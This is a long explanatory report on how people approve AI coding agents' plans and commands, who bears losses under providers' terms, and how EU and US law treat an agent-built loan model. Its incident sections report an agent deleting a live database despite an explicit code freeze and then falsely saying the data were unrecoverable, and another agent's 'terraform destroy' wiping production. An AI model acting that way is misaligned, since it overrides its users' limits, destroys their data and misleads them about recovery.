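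Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things. Setting their own rules did not make them stricter, and they blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two-thirds of the time.

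Most requests are harmless, which can explain much of the 97% approval rate but not why so many testers approved a clearly dangerous command. People can also save their attention for important requests only if they can recognise them. Downloading a public dataset is neither destructive nor unexpected when someone has asked for a model, so a sensible reviewer might well approve it quickly.

### Do reviewers notice wrong data?

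Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) studied people who had the time and materials to check an analysis properly. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, they gave 22 professionals at a software company AI-generated analyses, most of which contained errors. Participants could see the AI assistant's explanation, its code, a description of every column, and the data at each stage.

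Some of the errors resembled the lender's. In one task, the assistant had to find hotels whose ranking had got worse since 2021. It treated a column labelled "2021" as the hotel's rank in that year, when the column was only a marker. Two participants noticed the mistake. In another task, the assistant listed the top-rated Nivea products but left out the brand "Nivea Men". Participants discovered the omission by looking through the original data.

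Participants in the study usually started by following the assistant's procedure, and often turned to the data only after something looked wrong. This approach can fail when the procedure is sound but the data are not. One participant used the assistant's explanation and code to work out what the answer should be, then accepted the wrong answer because it matched. The study was designed to observe how people check analyses, so it does not reliably measure how often they succeed. Participants also had the advantage of a practice task that had shown them the assistant made mistakes.

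People without technical training do worse, even when they are looking for mistakes. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in eight AI-generated analyses of sales data. Participants read plain-language explanations instead of code. The researchers repeatedly warned them that the AI often made mistakes, and offered the top three performers a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay. Participants found a variety of real flaws, but they did not consistently detect any particular one, and all of them missed some serious ones.

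They were better at noticing an explicit mistake than something the AI had left out. For example, most did not notice that an analysis of sudden peaks in sales had ignored the time of year, although marketing professionals know that holidays affect sales. The lender's plan similarly left out the dataset's definition of default.

A second survey of 18 people tested whether a clearer layout would help. In one task, the AI had to find the best price within a range but tried only one price. Eight of nine people noticed this when the explanation separated the steps clearly, compared with five of ten in the original survey. When the explanation also suggested alternatives to each step, only four of nine noticed. On some other tasks the alternatives seemed to help, so the results do not clearly favour either layout.

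Automated reviewers can miss dataset problems too. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) describes a test in which language models graded an earthquake study and copies of it with planted errors. The original received an average mark of 95%, and a copy that named the wrong organisation as its data source received 93%. In another copy, the script generated random numbers and presented them as downloaded data. Six graders gave it zero, but one gave it full marks.

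Automated reviewers are more useful when the mistake is visible in the code. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), AI reviewers found data loaded in reverse chronological order and observations that the code had dropped without warning, problems that human reviewers had not raised. A lender could use such a reviewer alongside a person, but neither could tell from the code alone that "default" meant a payment one month late.

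Claude Code's automated check instead screens for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. As Anthropic described the original design, the check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not their results. It could therefore stop an agent from deleting the lender's records, but it would not receive the contents of a dataset the agent opened.

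### Approving plans and approving commands

People rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of commands, which suggests that they take plans more seriously. This may be because a plan is usually in ordinary language and concerns a goal that the user understands. Developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues also seem to pay more attention to an agent's direction than to its individual commands. When asked why they interrupted agents, 65% said that the agent had misunderstood the task, while 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

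But a rejection doesn't always mean the user caught an error, since they may reject a reasonable plan because they have thought of something better or want to add a detail. Anthropic's tester study did not include flawed plans, so it can't show how many flawed plans people would have caught.

An older experiment, *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), gives less reason for confidence. In it, 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking flights. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, and its initial plans for three of the tasks were flawed. Among people who could see the plans but not edit them, between 3% and 21% distrusted each flawed plan, and the rest believed it would produce the right result.

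Letting people edit the plans did not solve the problem. The flawed currency plan improved slightly, from 2.0 to about 2.4 on a five-point scale, but the three plans that started out perfect got worse. For the alarm-setting task, the success rate without later supervision fell from 95% to 75%. Current agents write much better plans than GPT-3.5 did, so users have fewer errors to find, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot.

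Checking individual steps did help with one task in the same experiment. The agent had a correct plan for a trip to Japan, but while carrying it out, it often chose an itinerary that did not match the request, a mistake that reviewing the plan could not have prevented. The agent succeeded in 3% to 6% of attempts when it worked alone and in 22% to 23% when people could check and correct each step.

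Plan approval is therefore better suited to questions about the goal and the method, while step-by-step approval can catch departures from the plan if people understand what each step does. For the lender, a plan was the best place to raise the definition of default. If the plan had included the compiler's definition, the analyst could have compared it with the lender's before clicking "approve".

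## Who bears the loss when the generated code runs, according to the tools' terms and in actual failures?

No applicant lost a loan until the lender had trained a model on the dataset and started using that model, and someone could have noticed the odd definition of default before then. Running generated code may leave no time to catch a mistake, because one command can delete a database in seconds.

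### From code on a screen to code that runs

Until someone runs generated code, a mistake in it wastes only the time needed to find and fix it, but running the code can cost money. If the thirty-cent job in Hugging Face's tutorial hung and nobody stopped it for 30 days, the bill would be $540 at the same hourly rate. The account holder normally owes such a bill whether or not the job produced anything useful. Under GitHub's *Terms of Service*, for example, users must pay any charge they incur through the service, and GitHub bills for usage beyond a plan's allowance after the month ends.

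Code also runs with somebody's credentials. An agent that uploads a model with an analyst's access token acts under the analyst's name, and the receiving site may be unable to distinguish the agent from the analyst. GitHub makes users responsible for all activity under their accounts. It also allows "machine accounts", used only for automated tasks, but the owner remains "ultimately responsible for the machine's actions".

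The most serious losses involve data, since some deletions are permanent and the records may describe people who have never heard of the agent. The person who runs the code may also not be the one who asked for it. For example, the analyst might approve a cleaning script that a colleague later finds in a shared folder and runs on the wrong database without the analyst's approval.

### What nine providers' terms have in common

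*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 policy documents for coding tools from nine providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Replit, as they stood in February 2026. The providers generally let users own the output and make them responsible for whether it is correct and legal. OpenAI's terms, for example, give users ownership of the output and require them to check its accuracy, with human review where appropriate. Anthropic's consumer terms include a warning in capital letters that use of the service is "solely at your own risk".

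The providers differ more in how they handle claims for money. Some limit their liability. Anthropic's consumer terms, for instance, set the limit at $100 or what the user has paid, whichever is greater. Many of the documents also contain an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's losses if a claim arises. Replit and JetBrains, which makes programming software, require users to indemnify them. OpenAI indemnifies business customers against claims about output, but not if they disabled or ignored the relevant citation, filtering or safety features. The indemnity doesn't cover test versions of its products.

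Treude's main criticism is that these documents treat delegation as ordinary use. Under them, a programmer who lets an agent work all night has the same responsibility for the result as one who accepts a single suggested line. Treude thinks this made sense when the tools mostly completed code that a person was typing, but fits poorly now that agents plan and carry out long tasks.

The providers have a reasonable case for some of these limits. A company that charges a small monthly fee can't know what every user's database is worth or whether a backup exists, and the user decides which credentials to hand over. But only the provider can change how the agent behaves, and it can learn from failures across all its users. Individual users also can't negotiate the terms. According to Treude, the products rarely show users these obligations, so many people will have seen them only when they opened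 an account, if at all.

### Cursor's two clauses on risk

Cursor is a coding tool that its maker, Anysphere, has renamed Grok Build. Clause 1.4 of Anysphere's *Terms of Service* makes users responsible for evaluating the tool's "Suggestions" and for "bearing all risks" of using them. Schneider (2025), in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*, traces the wording on risk to a June 2025 update. Under clause 1.7, users who turn on a feature that runs generated code without asking assume all the risks, including system outages and data loss. They are also "solely responsible" for having safeguards, testing and monitoring in place.

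Clause 1.7 doesn't apply to a user who approves every command by hand, but under clause 1.4 that user already bears the risks of using the code. Approving commands by hand therefore makes little difference to whether the user or Anysphere bears the loss, although reviewing each one may prevent more accidents.

The user would have a better argument against these clauses if the agent ran a command they had rejected than if it made an ordinary mistake. If automatic execution is off, the user rejects a command, and the agent carries it out another way, clause 1.7 doesn't apply, and it would be strange to say the user "used" a suggestion they rejected. Anysphere could still cite a separate clause that makes users responsible for all activity under their accounts, and a limit on its liability of $100 or the last six months' fees, whichever is greater. Someone paying $20 a month could therefore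 recover at most $120.

Companies can instead sign Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement*, which has the same clause on automatic execution but gives them somewhat more protection. Anysphere guarantees that the service will work substantially as its documentation describes, and defends customers against claims that a suggestion infringes intellectual property such as copyright. The general limit on Anysphere's liability rises to a year's fees, which would be $4,800 for a lender with ten users at an assumed $40 a month each.

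None of this would help the lender much if the agent deleted its customer records. The agreement excludes compensation for lost data, even when the loss is direct, and leaves the customer responsible for backups. The limit on damages does not apply in cases of gross negligence, but the separate exclusion for lost data has no such exception. All these limits apply only as far as the law permits.

The table compares the main provisions with GitHub's terms for individual users.

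| Issue | Anysphere, individual users | Anysphere, business customers | GitHub, individual users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the output | User evaluates suggestions and bears all risks of using them | Customer evaluates the risks of using suggestions | User reviews, tests and validates output before use |
| Automatic execution | User assumes all risks | Customer assumes all risks | No specific clause |
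| Lost data | User assumes the risk if automatic execution is on | Anysphere excludes compensation | GitHub excludes compensation |
| Limit on damages | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Twelve months' fees, with exceptions | No stated sum, but many kinds of loss excluded |
| Claims that output infringes copyright | No indemnity for the user | Anysphere indemnifies the customer, with exceptions | User indemnifies GitHub |

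Both sets of Anysphere's terms forbid users to send the company data regulated by certain laws, including the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which requires American financial firms to protect their customers' information. If the lender has the agent train on its own loan records instead of public data, and the contents of those records reach Anysphere, the lender may have broken its contract. The business agreement's limit on damages doesn't protect a customer who breaks this rule, and the customer must indemnify Anysphere against any resulting claims by outsiders.

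The lender could reduce this risk by having the agent write code against made-up records with the same columns, then running the code on the real records somewhere the agent can't read them. The lender would still need to check which error messages and results go back to the agent, since these can contain real customer details.

### GitHub's duty to review, test and validate

GitHub's terms for individual users, in force since April 2026, are more specific about checking. Users are responsible for "reviewing, testing, and validating any Output before use". They must also work out whether the output needs a third party's licence, and they agree to indemnify GitHub for output they build into their products.

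The duty to test is difficult in practice because testing code usually means running it. A careful user can run it on a copy of the data, with credentials that can't change anything important. If the agent runs its script on live data before the user reads it, the user may already have failed in this duty. Testing may also miss the problem, as it did for the lender's analyst.

Business customers have different terms, which GitHub lists on its *Customer Terms* page, and those who buy through Microsoft have a Microsoft agreement instead. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) searched three of GitHub's documents for business customers and found no express duty to check output, though they note that the law may impose one.

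So who bears the contractual risk depends on whether the analyst or the lender is the customer. If the lender has a business agreement with Anysphere, that agreement covers the analyst's use of the tool at work, and the lender is responsible to Anysphere for what the analyst does. If the analyst used a personal account for the job, the individual terms may bind the analyst instead. The employment contract and the law, not Anysphere's terms, determine whether the lender may discipline the analyst or recover money from them.

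### Whether a dataset counts as output

These contracts mostly concern "output" or "suggestions", which raises a problem when the agent picks an existing dataset. GitHub defines output as "responses and suggestions, including code or other material" that an AI feature generates. Anysphere's similar definition covers code, outputs or other functions that the service returns in response to what the user provides.

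If an agent writes "use this loan dataset" in its plan, both that suggestion and the code that downloads the dataset are output. The loan records would clearly be output too if the agent had invented them, but somebody else compiled them, so in ordinary language the AI didn't generate them. The analyst's duty to validate the output would then cover the choice of dataset and the code that loads it, but perhaps not every label in the file. GitHub might reply that nobody can validate the choice of a dataset without looking at what it contains.

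The distinction also affects ownership. The companies give up any rights they have in the output, but they have none in someone else's dataset, so the lender might own the training script without having any right to use the data. Anysphere's indemnity for business customers doesn't cover material Anysphere didn't create, or claims that arise from combining its suggestions with materials it hasn't approved in writing. If whoever compiled the loan dataset sued over the licence, the lender would probably have to defend itself.

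Anthropic's consumer terms avoid part of this problem. Treude reports that they refer to "Actions" as well as outputs, and that they define Actions to include "software manipulation" and "system interactions". Finding and downloading a dataset fits that description better than "output". The wider wording mainly helps Anthropic, since users bear the risk of the agent's actions as well as its text.

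If the publisher uploaded the loan data to GitHub, GitHub's terms also apply. They make the publisher responsible for the content and "any harm resulting from it", while a user who downloads the data accepts the risk of loss from using it. Both agree to release GitHub from claims connected with any dispute between them. These are promises to GitHub, so the lender may not be able to enforce the publisher's promise.

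### People who never agreed to the terms

The refused loan applicant has no contract with the toolmaker. In its terms, GitHub disclaims liability "to you or any third party" for various losses, but a contract ordinarily can't take rights away from someone who never agreed to it, or give that person new ones. Anysphere's business agreement gives no rights to outsiders other than the company's own affiliates. The lender promised only Anysphere that it would evaluate the tool's suggestions, so the applicant can't sue the lender for breaking that promise.

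Any claim the applicant has must come from law outside these contracts, but the contracts may still affect who finally pays. If the applicant successfully sued the toolmaker, the toolmaker might demand the money from the lender under an indemnity. The toolmaker would still bear the loss if the indemnity didn't cover the claim, a court wouldn't enforce it, or the lender couldn't pay, for example because it was bankrupt.

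### The database Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app with Replit's agent. Replit also hosts the apps its agent writes. After about nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr.

Nobody approved the deletion. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning no changes were allowed, and repeated it eleven times in capital letters. Fortune (2025) reported that he had also told the agent not to proceed without human approval. According to SaaStr, Replit's system had no way to enforce a freeze, so the requirement for human approval existed only in his messages to the agent.

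The app also used one database for both development and live data. SaaStr asks whether this was its own fault, and answers that it never occurred to the team that the two would be the same. When the agent's queries came back empty, it ran destructive commands on the live records.

The agent then generated text calling the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and wrongly claiming that Lemkin could not restore the data. He restored it anyway. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback function that covered database changes. This is a fair criticism of how Lemkin handled the recovery, and he later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim, but it is a weaker criticism of his part in the deletion, which he had done a lot to prevent.

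Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". NDTV reported that he promised Lemkin a refund "for the trouble" and an investigation. Within days Replit announced separate databases for development and live use, an easier way to restore earlier versions, and a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that they would enforce a real code freeze.

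Masad publicly accepted the blame for the deletion, but Replit did not take on a general duty to compensate users whose data its agent destroys. The Replit terms that Treude read are dated 8 August 2025, about three weeks after the deletion. They disclaim responsibility for the accuracy of content and require users to cover Replit's losses from their use of the platform.

The new arrangement prevents a repeat of the same accident, but an agent's work can still affect the live database. According to Replit, when a user publishes an app, the system copies any structural changes made with the agent, including deleted columns or tables, from the development database to the live one. A user who clicks "publish" may therefore be approving a deletion made earlier in the development database, where it seemed harmless.

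### The lost course database at DataTalks.Club

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data and machine learning engineering. In early 2026, he was using Claude Code to move another website onto the Amazon cloud account that the courses used. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude advised against sharing the infrastructure, but he wanted to avoid the cost and trouble of keeping two setups.

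Grigorev managed the servers with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources and lists them in a "state file". A mistake in setting up a new laptop led to duplicate resources, and the agent began removing them. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* explains that he didn't notice the agent unpack an old archive and replace the current state file with an earlier one. The agent then proposed running "terraform destroy", and he didn't stop it because this seemed logical to him, since Terraform had created the resources. The command removed the servers, the network and the database holding years of course data. It also deleted the recovery snapshots, according to Tom's Hardware.

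Unlike Lemkin, Grigorev let the command run. His account establishes that he knew about it and chose not to intervene, but it doesn't establish that he clicked a prompt to approve it. The command looks alarming to anyone who knows Terraform, and he knows it well enough to teach it. But "terraform destroy" doesn't list the resources it will delete. Those depended on the state file, which the agent had replaced earlier. To understand what he was allowing, he would have had to notice the replacement or ask for a list of the resources before the command ran.

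Grigorev blamed himself in the title of his account, which begins "How I Dropped", and Tom's Hardware also attributed the loss to improper supervision. Anthropic's consumer terms likewise place the risk of the agent's actions on users. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev discussed the loss, his recovery from it, and the precautions he now uses. He also pays Amazon 10% more, according to the title of his account.

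### Why the blame fell on different people

Lemkin had forbidden changes and Grigorev had let the command go ahead, which explains part of the difference in how people assigned blame, but control over the setup probably explains more. Replit had built the system that gave its agent access to live data, and customers could not add the missing separation themselves. Grigorev had set up his own cloud account and chosen to share it between two sites, and he could have limited what the agent could delete. In both cases, the party that accepted the blame was also best placed to prevent a repeat.

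Two cases can't establish a general rule, and both became known because the user wrote about them. Replit was answering a well-known customer in public, so it had a commercial reason to apologise. It might have only pointed a user with fewer followers to its terms.

If the lender's agent wiped its customer records, blame would again depend partly on how the agent got permission to change them. Suppose the analyst had given it a password that allowed changes to the live database, although training a model only requires reading the data. The lender would then be in much the same position as Grigorev, and someone there should have supplied a read-only password. If the toolmaker hosted the database and gave the agent full access by default, the lender could make Lemkin's complaint. It would have a good argument that the toolmaker was to blame, but under terms like Anysphere's business agreement,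 it might still receive nothing for the lost data.

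## What does the law require of whoever builds and uses the model?

Whether the refused applicant has a claim depends on legislation and case law, which differ between the European Union and the United States. The lender in the example could be in either.

### Why the loan model counts as high-risk in the EU

Most duties in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, concern "high-risk" systems, which include those used to evaluate people's creditworthiness. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with the changes that took effect in July 2026.

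According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), high-risk systems include those that score people on their income and payment behaviour to support decisions about consumer credit or mortgages. The category excludes systems that assess only companies, mainly detect fraud, or are used only for leisure and travel loans. The lender's model predicts whether individual applicants will repay, so it is high-risk if the lender offers ordinary consumer loans. The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July 2026. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively (DLA Piper, 2026).

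A person's approval doesn't take the model out of this category, because under the draft guidelines classification depends on what a system is for, regardless of human involvement. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work, but never those that profile people. Predicting how likely an individual is to default is almost certainly profiling.

The coding agent is probably not high-risk, because the Act classifies a system by the purpose its maker gives it. Farrag and Saber found nothing in the classification that covers coding agents. A toolmaker could still bring its product into the category by advertising it for credit scoring. According to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), a contract term that forbids high-risk uses isn't enough on its own to keep a tool out of the category if other materials suggest that the tool is meant for those uses.

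The agent's role after building the model might also matter. Under the draft guidelines, AI systems that jointly influence a decision about a person count as one system, even if each would be exempt on its own. An agent that wrote the training code and then stopped has no part in decisions about applicants. But if the lender also had the agent write a recommendation on each application, a regulator could treat the agent and the model as a single high-risk system.

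### The postponed dates

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses listed in Annex III of the Act. For AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as toys and medical devices, the duties begin on 2 August 2028.

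A private company's system already in use by then is exempt from these duties unless its design later changes significantly. A lender that starts using its model in 2026 and leaves the design alone may therefore never have to meet them. It is unclear whether retraining on different data would count as a significant change. If it did, a lender that replaced its dataset to correct the definition of default could make the corrected model subject to the Act, even though the faulty one was not.

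Since February 2025, organisations that provide or use AI systems have had to attend to their staff's AI literacy, and this duty covers the lender's use of the coding agent. The Omnibus softened the duty in July 2026, so the lender must now take measures to support the analyst's knowledge of AI but does not have to guarantee any particular level.

### The lender as provider and deployer

The Act divides most of the duties between a "provider" and a "deployer". A provider is a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use". A deployer uses a system under its own authority.

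The lender probably fits both definitions, because it had the model developed and then started using it on applicants. Having a system developed is enough, so it doesn't matter whether an employee, a contractor or a coding agent wrote the code. The toolmaker did not put the loan model into service, so it is not the model's provider.

The lender might object that an internal model has no name or trademark. If that argument succeeded, many systems that companies build for themselves would have no provider, and the words "for own use" would have little effect. A court would probably reject the argument, but none has had to decide because the duties do not yet apply.

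The lender could also become a provider without training a model. If its staff gave loan applications to a general-purpose chatbot and asked it who should get credit, they would be changing the chatbot's purpose to a high-risk one. Under Article 25, the lender would then become the provider of that system.

The analyst is probably neither a provider nor a deployer, because the analyst worked on the lender's behalf throughout. However, Article 17 requires a provider's quality management to set out the responsibilities of its management and staff. A small lender that had never made anyone responsible for checking models would have to assign that responsibility, although financial institutions can meet most of this duty by following the governance rules they already have.

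The Act excludes research, testing and development before a system goes into service, except for tests in real-world conditions, so the lender doesn't break the Act when the analyst approves a training run without reading the plan. But before using the model on applicants, the lender must prepare technical documentation, assess whether the model meets the requirements, sign a declaration that it does, and register it in an EU database. The lender would assess its own model, because only some biometric systems among the uses in Annex III may need an outside assessor.

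### What Article 10 requires of the data

Article 10 covers the kind of mistake that led to the wrong refusals. It requires a provider to manage its training and test data in a way that suits the system's purpose. The table shows how the main requirements apply to the lender.

| Article 10 requirement | What the lender would need to find out |
|---|---|
| Origin of the data and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection | Who compiled the loan records, and why |
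| Preparation, including labelling and cleaning | How the compiler marked defaults, and which rows the agent removed |
| Assumptions about what the data measure | Whether "default" means the same in the dataset as it does at the lender |
| Quantity and suitability | Whether the lender's own records would be a better source |
| Possible bias, and measures against it | Whether the model treats some groups of applicants unfairly |
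| Gaps and shortcomings | How to allow for the absence of people whom lenders refused |
| The setting in which the system will be used | Whether the borrowers resemble the lender's applicants |

A plan that lists the dataset's name, the number of rows and the split covers very little of this. To meet the requirement on assumptions, someone would have to find out how the dataset's compiler defined default and compare that with the lender's own definition.

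The provider must use relevant data that represent the applicants well enough, but it needs to avoid errors and gaps only "to the best extent possible". A lender that had studied the documentation and tested a sample of the records could argue that it had done enough, even if it missed the rule about late payments. That argument would be much weaker if nobody had opened the documentation.

Checking for bias can require information that lenders do not normally hold. To find out whether the model refuses more people of one ethnic origin, for example, the lender would need to know applicants' ethnic origins, which data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The Omnibus added Article 4a, which allows providers and deployers to use such information for this purpose when it is strictly necessary and other data would not be enough. One condition is that no other party may receive or access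 the information. The lender might break this condition if it gave the information to a coding agent running on the toolmaker's servers.

### Logs and human oversight

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. For the loan model, these events might include each application it scored and the version that produced the score. Article 12 does not clearly cover the coding agent's record of building the model, although the lender would need some of the same information for its technical documentation.

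The lender must keep the logs for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose requires it. Six months would often be too short for loans, because borrowers may default years after the model has scored them. The technical documentation must be kept for ten years.

Article 14 requires providers to design their systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". The analyst approved the code before the model had assessed any applicants, so the approval cannot meet this requirement, however carefully the analyst read the plan.

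The people who oversee the model must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the lender must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, such as a loan officer who reviews each proposed refusal and can overturn it. The Act requires a second person's confirmation only for certain biometric systems, so one officer may be enough. Even a careful officer might not realise that the scores treated late payers as defaulters unless the lender had already discovered this and included it in the instructions.

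Article 26 also requires the lender to monitor the model and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk AI system. If the lender has reason to think the model threatens people's fundamental rights, it must stop using the model and inform the authorities. The applicant's complaint might lead the lender to that conclusion. Article 27 requires the lender to assess the model's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. Most private companies don't have this duty, but those that use AI for credit scoring do.

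When the provider and deployer are separate companies, each has some reason to check the other. The provider writes the instructions, and the deployer reports faults to it. A lender that builds its own model is both provider and deployer, so it loses this check, although it must still report serious incidents to the authorities.

### Toolmakers and dataset publishers under Article 25

Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company supplying tools, services or components "used or integrated in" it. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines, which for large companies can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

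It is unclear whether this requirement covers a coding agent. The agent is not integrated in the loan model, which would keep working if the lender cancelled its subscription to the agent. But a later passage of the same article refers to tools "used for" high-risk systems, and the Act's preamble mentions tools supplied for training and testing models. Under this broader reading, a toolmaker would need an agreement with every customer whose agent builds a credit model, though it may not know who they are. The Commission planned to publish guidelines on these responsibilities during 2026, according to a list reproduced in EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

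Suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless what they publish is a general-purpose AI model. The article doesn't mention datasets, so the publisher of the loan data probably has no duty under it to explain how the compiler defined default, even though the publisher may be best placed to do so.

If the lender instead turns an existing AI system into a credit scorer, as in the chatbot example, the system's original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and give the lender access for testing. The provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating in advance that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

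### Personal data and copyright

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies if the loan records describe identifiable people. Its main duties fall on the "controller", the person or body that decides why and how to process personal data. The controller needs a legal basis for using the data and must normally inform the people concerned.

The lender is probably the controller, because it decided the purpose of the training. The agent chose the dataset, but only a person or body can be a controller, and the toolmaker had no purpose of its own for those records. If the data pass through the toolmaker's servers, the toolmaker is probably a "processor", which handles data on the controller's instructions. A processor that starts determining purposes and means for itself becomes a controller for that processing. No court appears to have decided whether a toolmaker could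 become a controller because its agent independently chose a dataset.

The applicant also has rights over the use of the finished model. The GDPR restricts automated decisions and gives people the right to contest them. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A loan officer who always follows the model's score might therefore not count as enough human involvement. The applicant can seek compensation for damage, including distress, caused by a breach of these rules.

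Copyright is a smaller problem for loan records than for books or photographs, because it does not protect facts. But EU law gives a database's maker a separate right to stop others from extracting a substantial part of it. Companies may still copy material for data mining if they have lawful access and the rightholder has not reserved this use. Because the agent copies the data for the lender, the lender would be the obvious target of a claim.

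The United States has no comparable database right, but its courts have reached conflicting decisions on training with copyrighted material. In 2025 one federal judge rejected a fair use defence in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, where a company had used legal summaries to train a competing research tool. Another accepted the defence for training on books in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, but not for keeping a library of pirated copies. How an agent obtains its data may therefore matter as well as how it uses them.

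### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under rules from 1985. Under the new directive, software, including AI systems, counts as a product. A manufacturer can owe compensation for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless.

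Someone who develops a product for their own use also counts as a manufacturer. The lender could therefore be the manufacturer of its loan model, while the toolmaker is the manufacturer of the coding agent. The maker of a defective component can also be liable if the component made the finished product defective and the product's manufacturer had agreed to its inclusion.

A coding agent might be a component because the definition covers intangible items and certain digital services that are integrated into a product or connected with it. An agent that stays connected and updates the model would fit this definition fairly well. An agent that only writes the code is harder to include because it is more like a tool used to make the product, as a sewing machine is used to make a shirt.

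The toolmaker's opponents might then argue that the generated code is the component. The toolmaker could reply that the lender had the code made for its own product and is therefore the code's manufacturer. It could also point to the directive's preamble, which says that mere source code is not a product. No court has settled whether a coding agent or its output is a component, and the new rules are only just taking effect.

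The refused applicant would probably gain nothing from winning this argument. The directive entitles individuals to compensation for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data they do not use professionally. Its preamble excludes purely financial loss and discrimination. Unless the refusal caused a medically recognised psychological injury, the applicant would need another basis for a claim.

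The directive could help a private individual if a defective agent deleted their photographs. It does not allow manufacturers to limit this liability by contract, so a clause capping damages at $100 would not apply to the claim. The lender could not use the directive to recover the value of its customer records, because it is a company and uses the records professionally.

### California's AB 316 and negligence

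In the United States, the applicant would rely mostly on general state law and consumer protection statutes. Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule could apply to both the lender and the toolmaker.

In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

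AB 316 does not create a new right to compensation. The applicant still has to prove a claim, and a defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was partly at fault. The lender could not defend itself by saying that the agent chose the dataset on its own, but it could produce evidence that the publisher had concealed how the compiler defined default.

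The most general claim is negligence. The applicant would have to show that the lender owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused a loss that the law compensates. An employer is normally liable for negligence that its employees commit in the course of their work, so the applicant could sue the lender even if the analyst was the careless one. The analyst should have read the dataset's documentation if a reasonably careful person in the same job would have read it.

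Proving a duty of care might be harder than proving carelessness, because American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), the Supreme Court of California held that a lender had no general negligence duty to take care when handling a borrower's application to modify a loan. The case concerned an existing borrower, but it would still be a serious obstacle for a refused applicant. The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives more specific protection by prohibiting discrimination and entitling refused applicants to the lender's reasons.

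Legal scholars disagree about how well negligence suits AI. Andrew Selbst argues in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) that people who rely on AI may be unable to predict its individual errors, so victims could go uncompensated because the user acted reasonably. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin are more confident that existing legal ideas can be applied to AI. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they propose judging AI by objective standards of behaviour and holding the people and companies behind it to a duty to reduce risks.

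Selbst's concern applies more to an agent that unexpectedly deletes a database than to the lender's dataset. Anyone could have asked what "default" meant without predicting how the agent would behave, and the answer would have been the same whoever chose the data. But if the documentation did not define the term, the lender might have acted reasonably and still refused the wrong people. No court appears to have applied AB 316 or ordinary negligence to a pipeline built by a coding agent.

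### American guidance on bank models

For 15 years, the Federal Reserve's letter SR 11-7 was the best-known American guidance on how banks should check their models. The Federal Reserve replaced it on 17 April 2026 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Two other bank regulators issued the same guidance, including the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which announced it in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

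The guidance is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They may still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or to unsafe banking. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it can be relevant to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models. A lender that is not a bank may fall outside these regulators' supervision.

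The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly, but it covers other AI models. At a large bank, it would apply to a loan-default model but not to the agent that built it. Regulators still expect banks to choose suitable controls for tools outside its scope. According to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance*, the regulators plan to ask for information about AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

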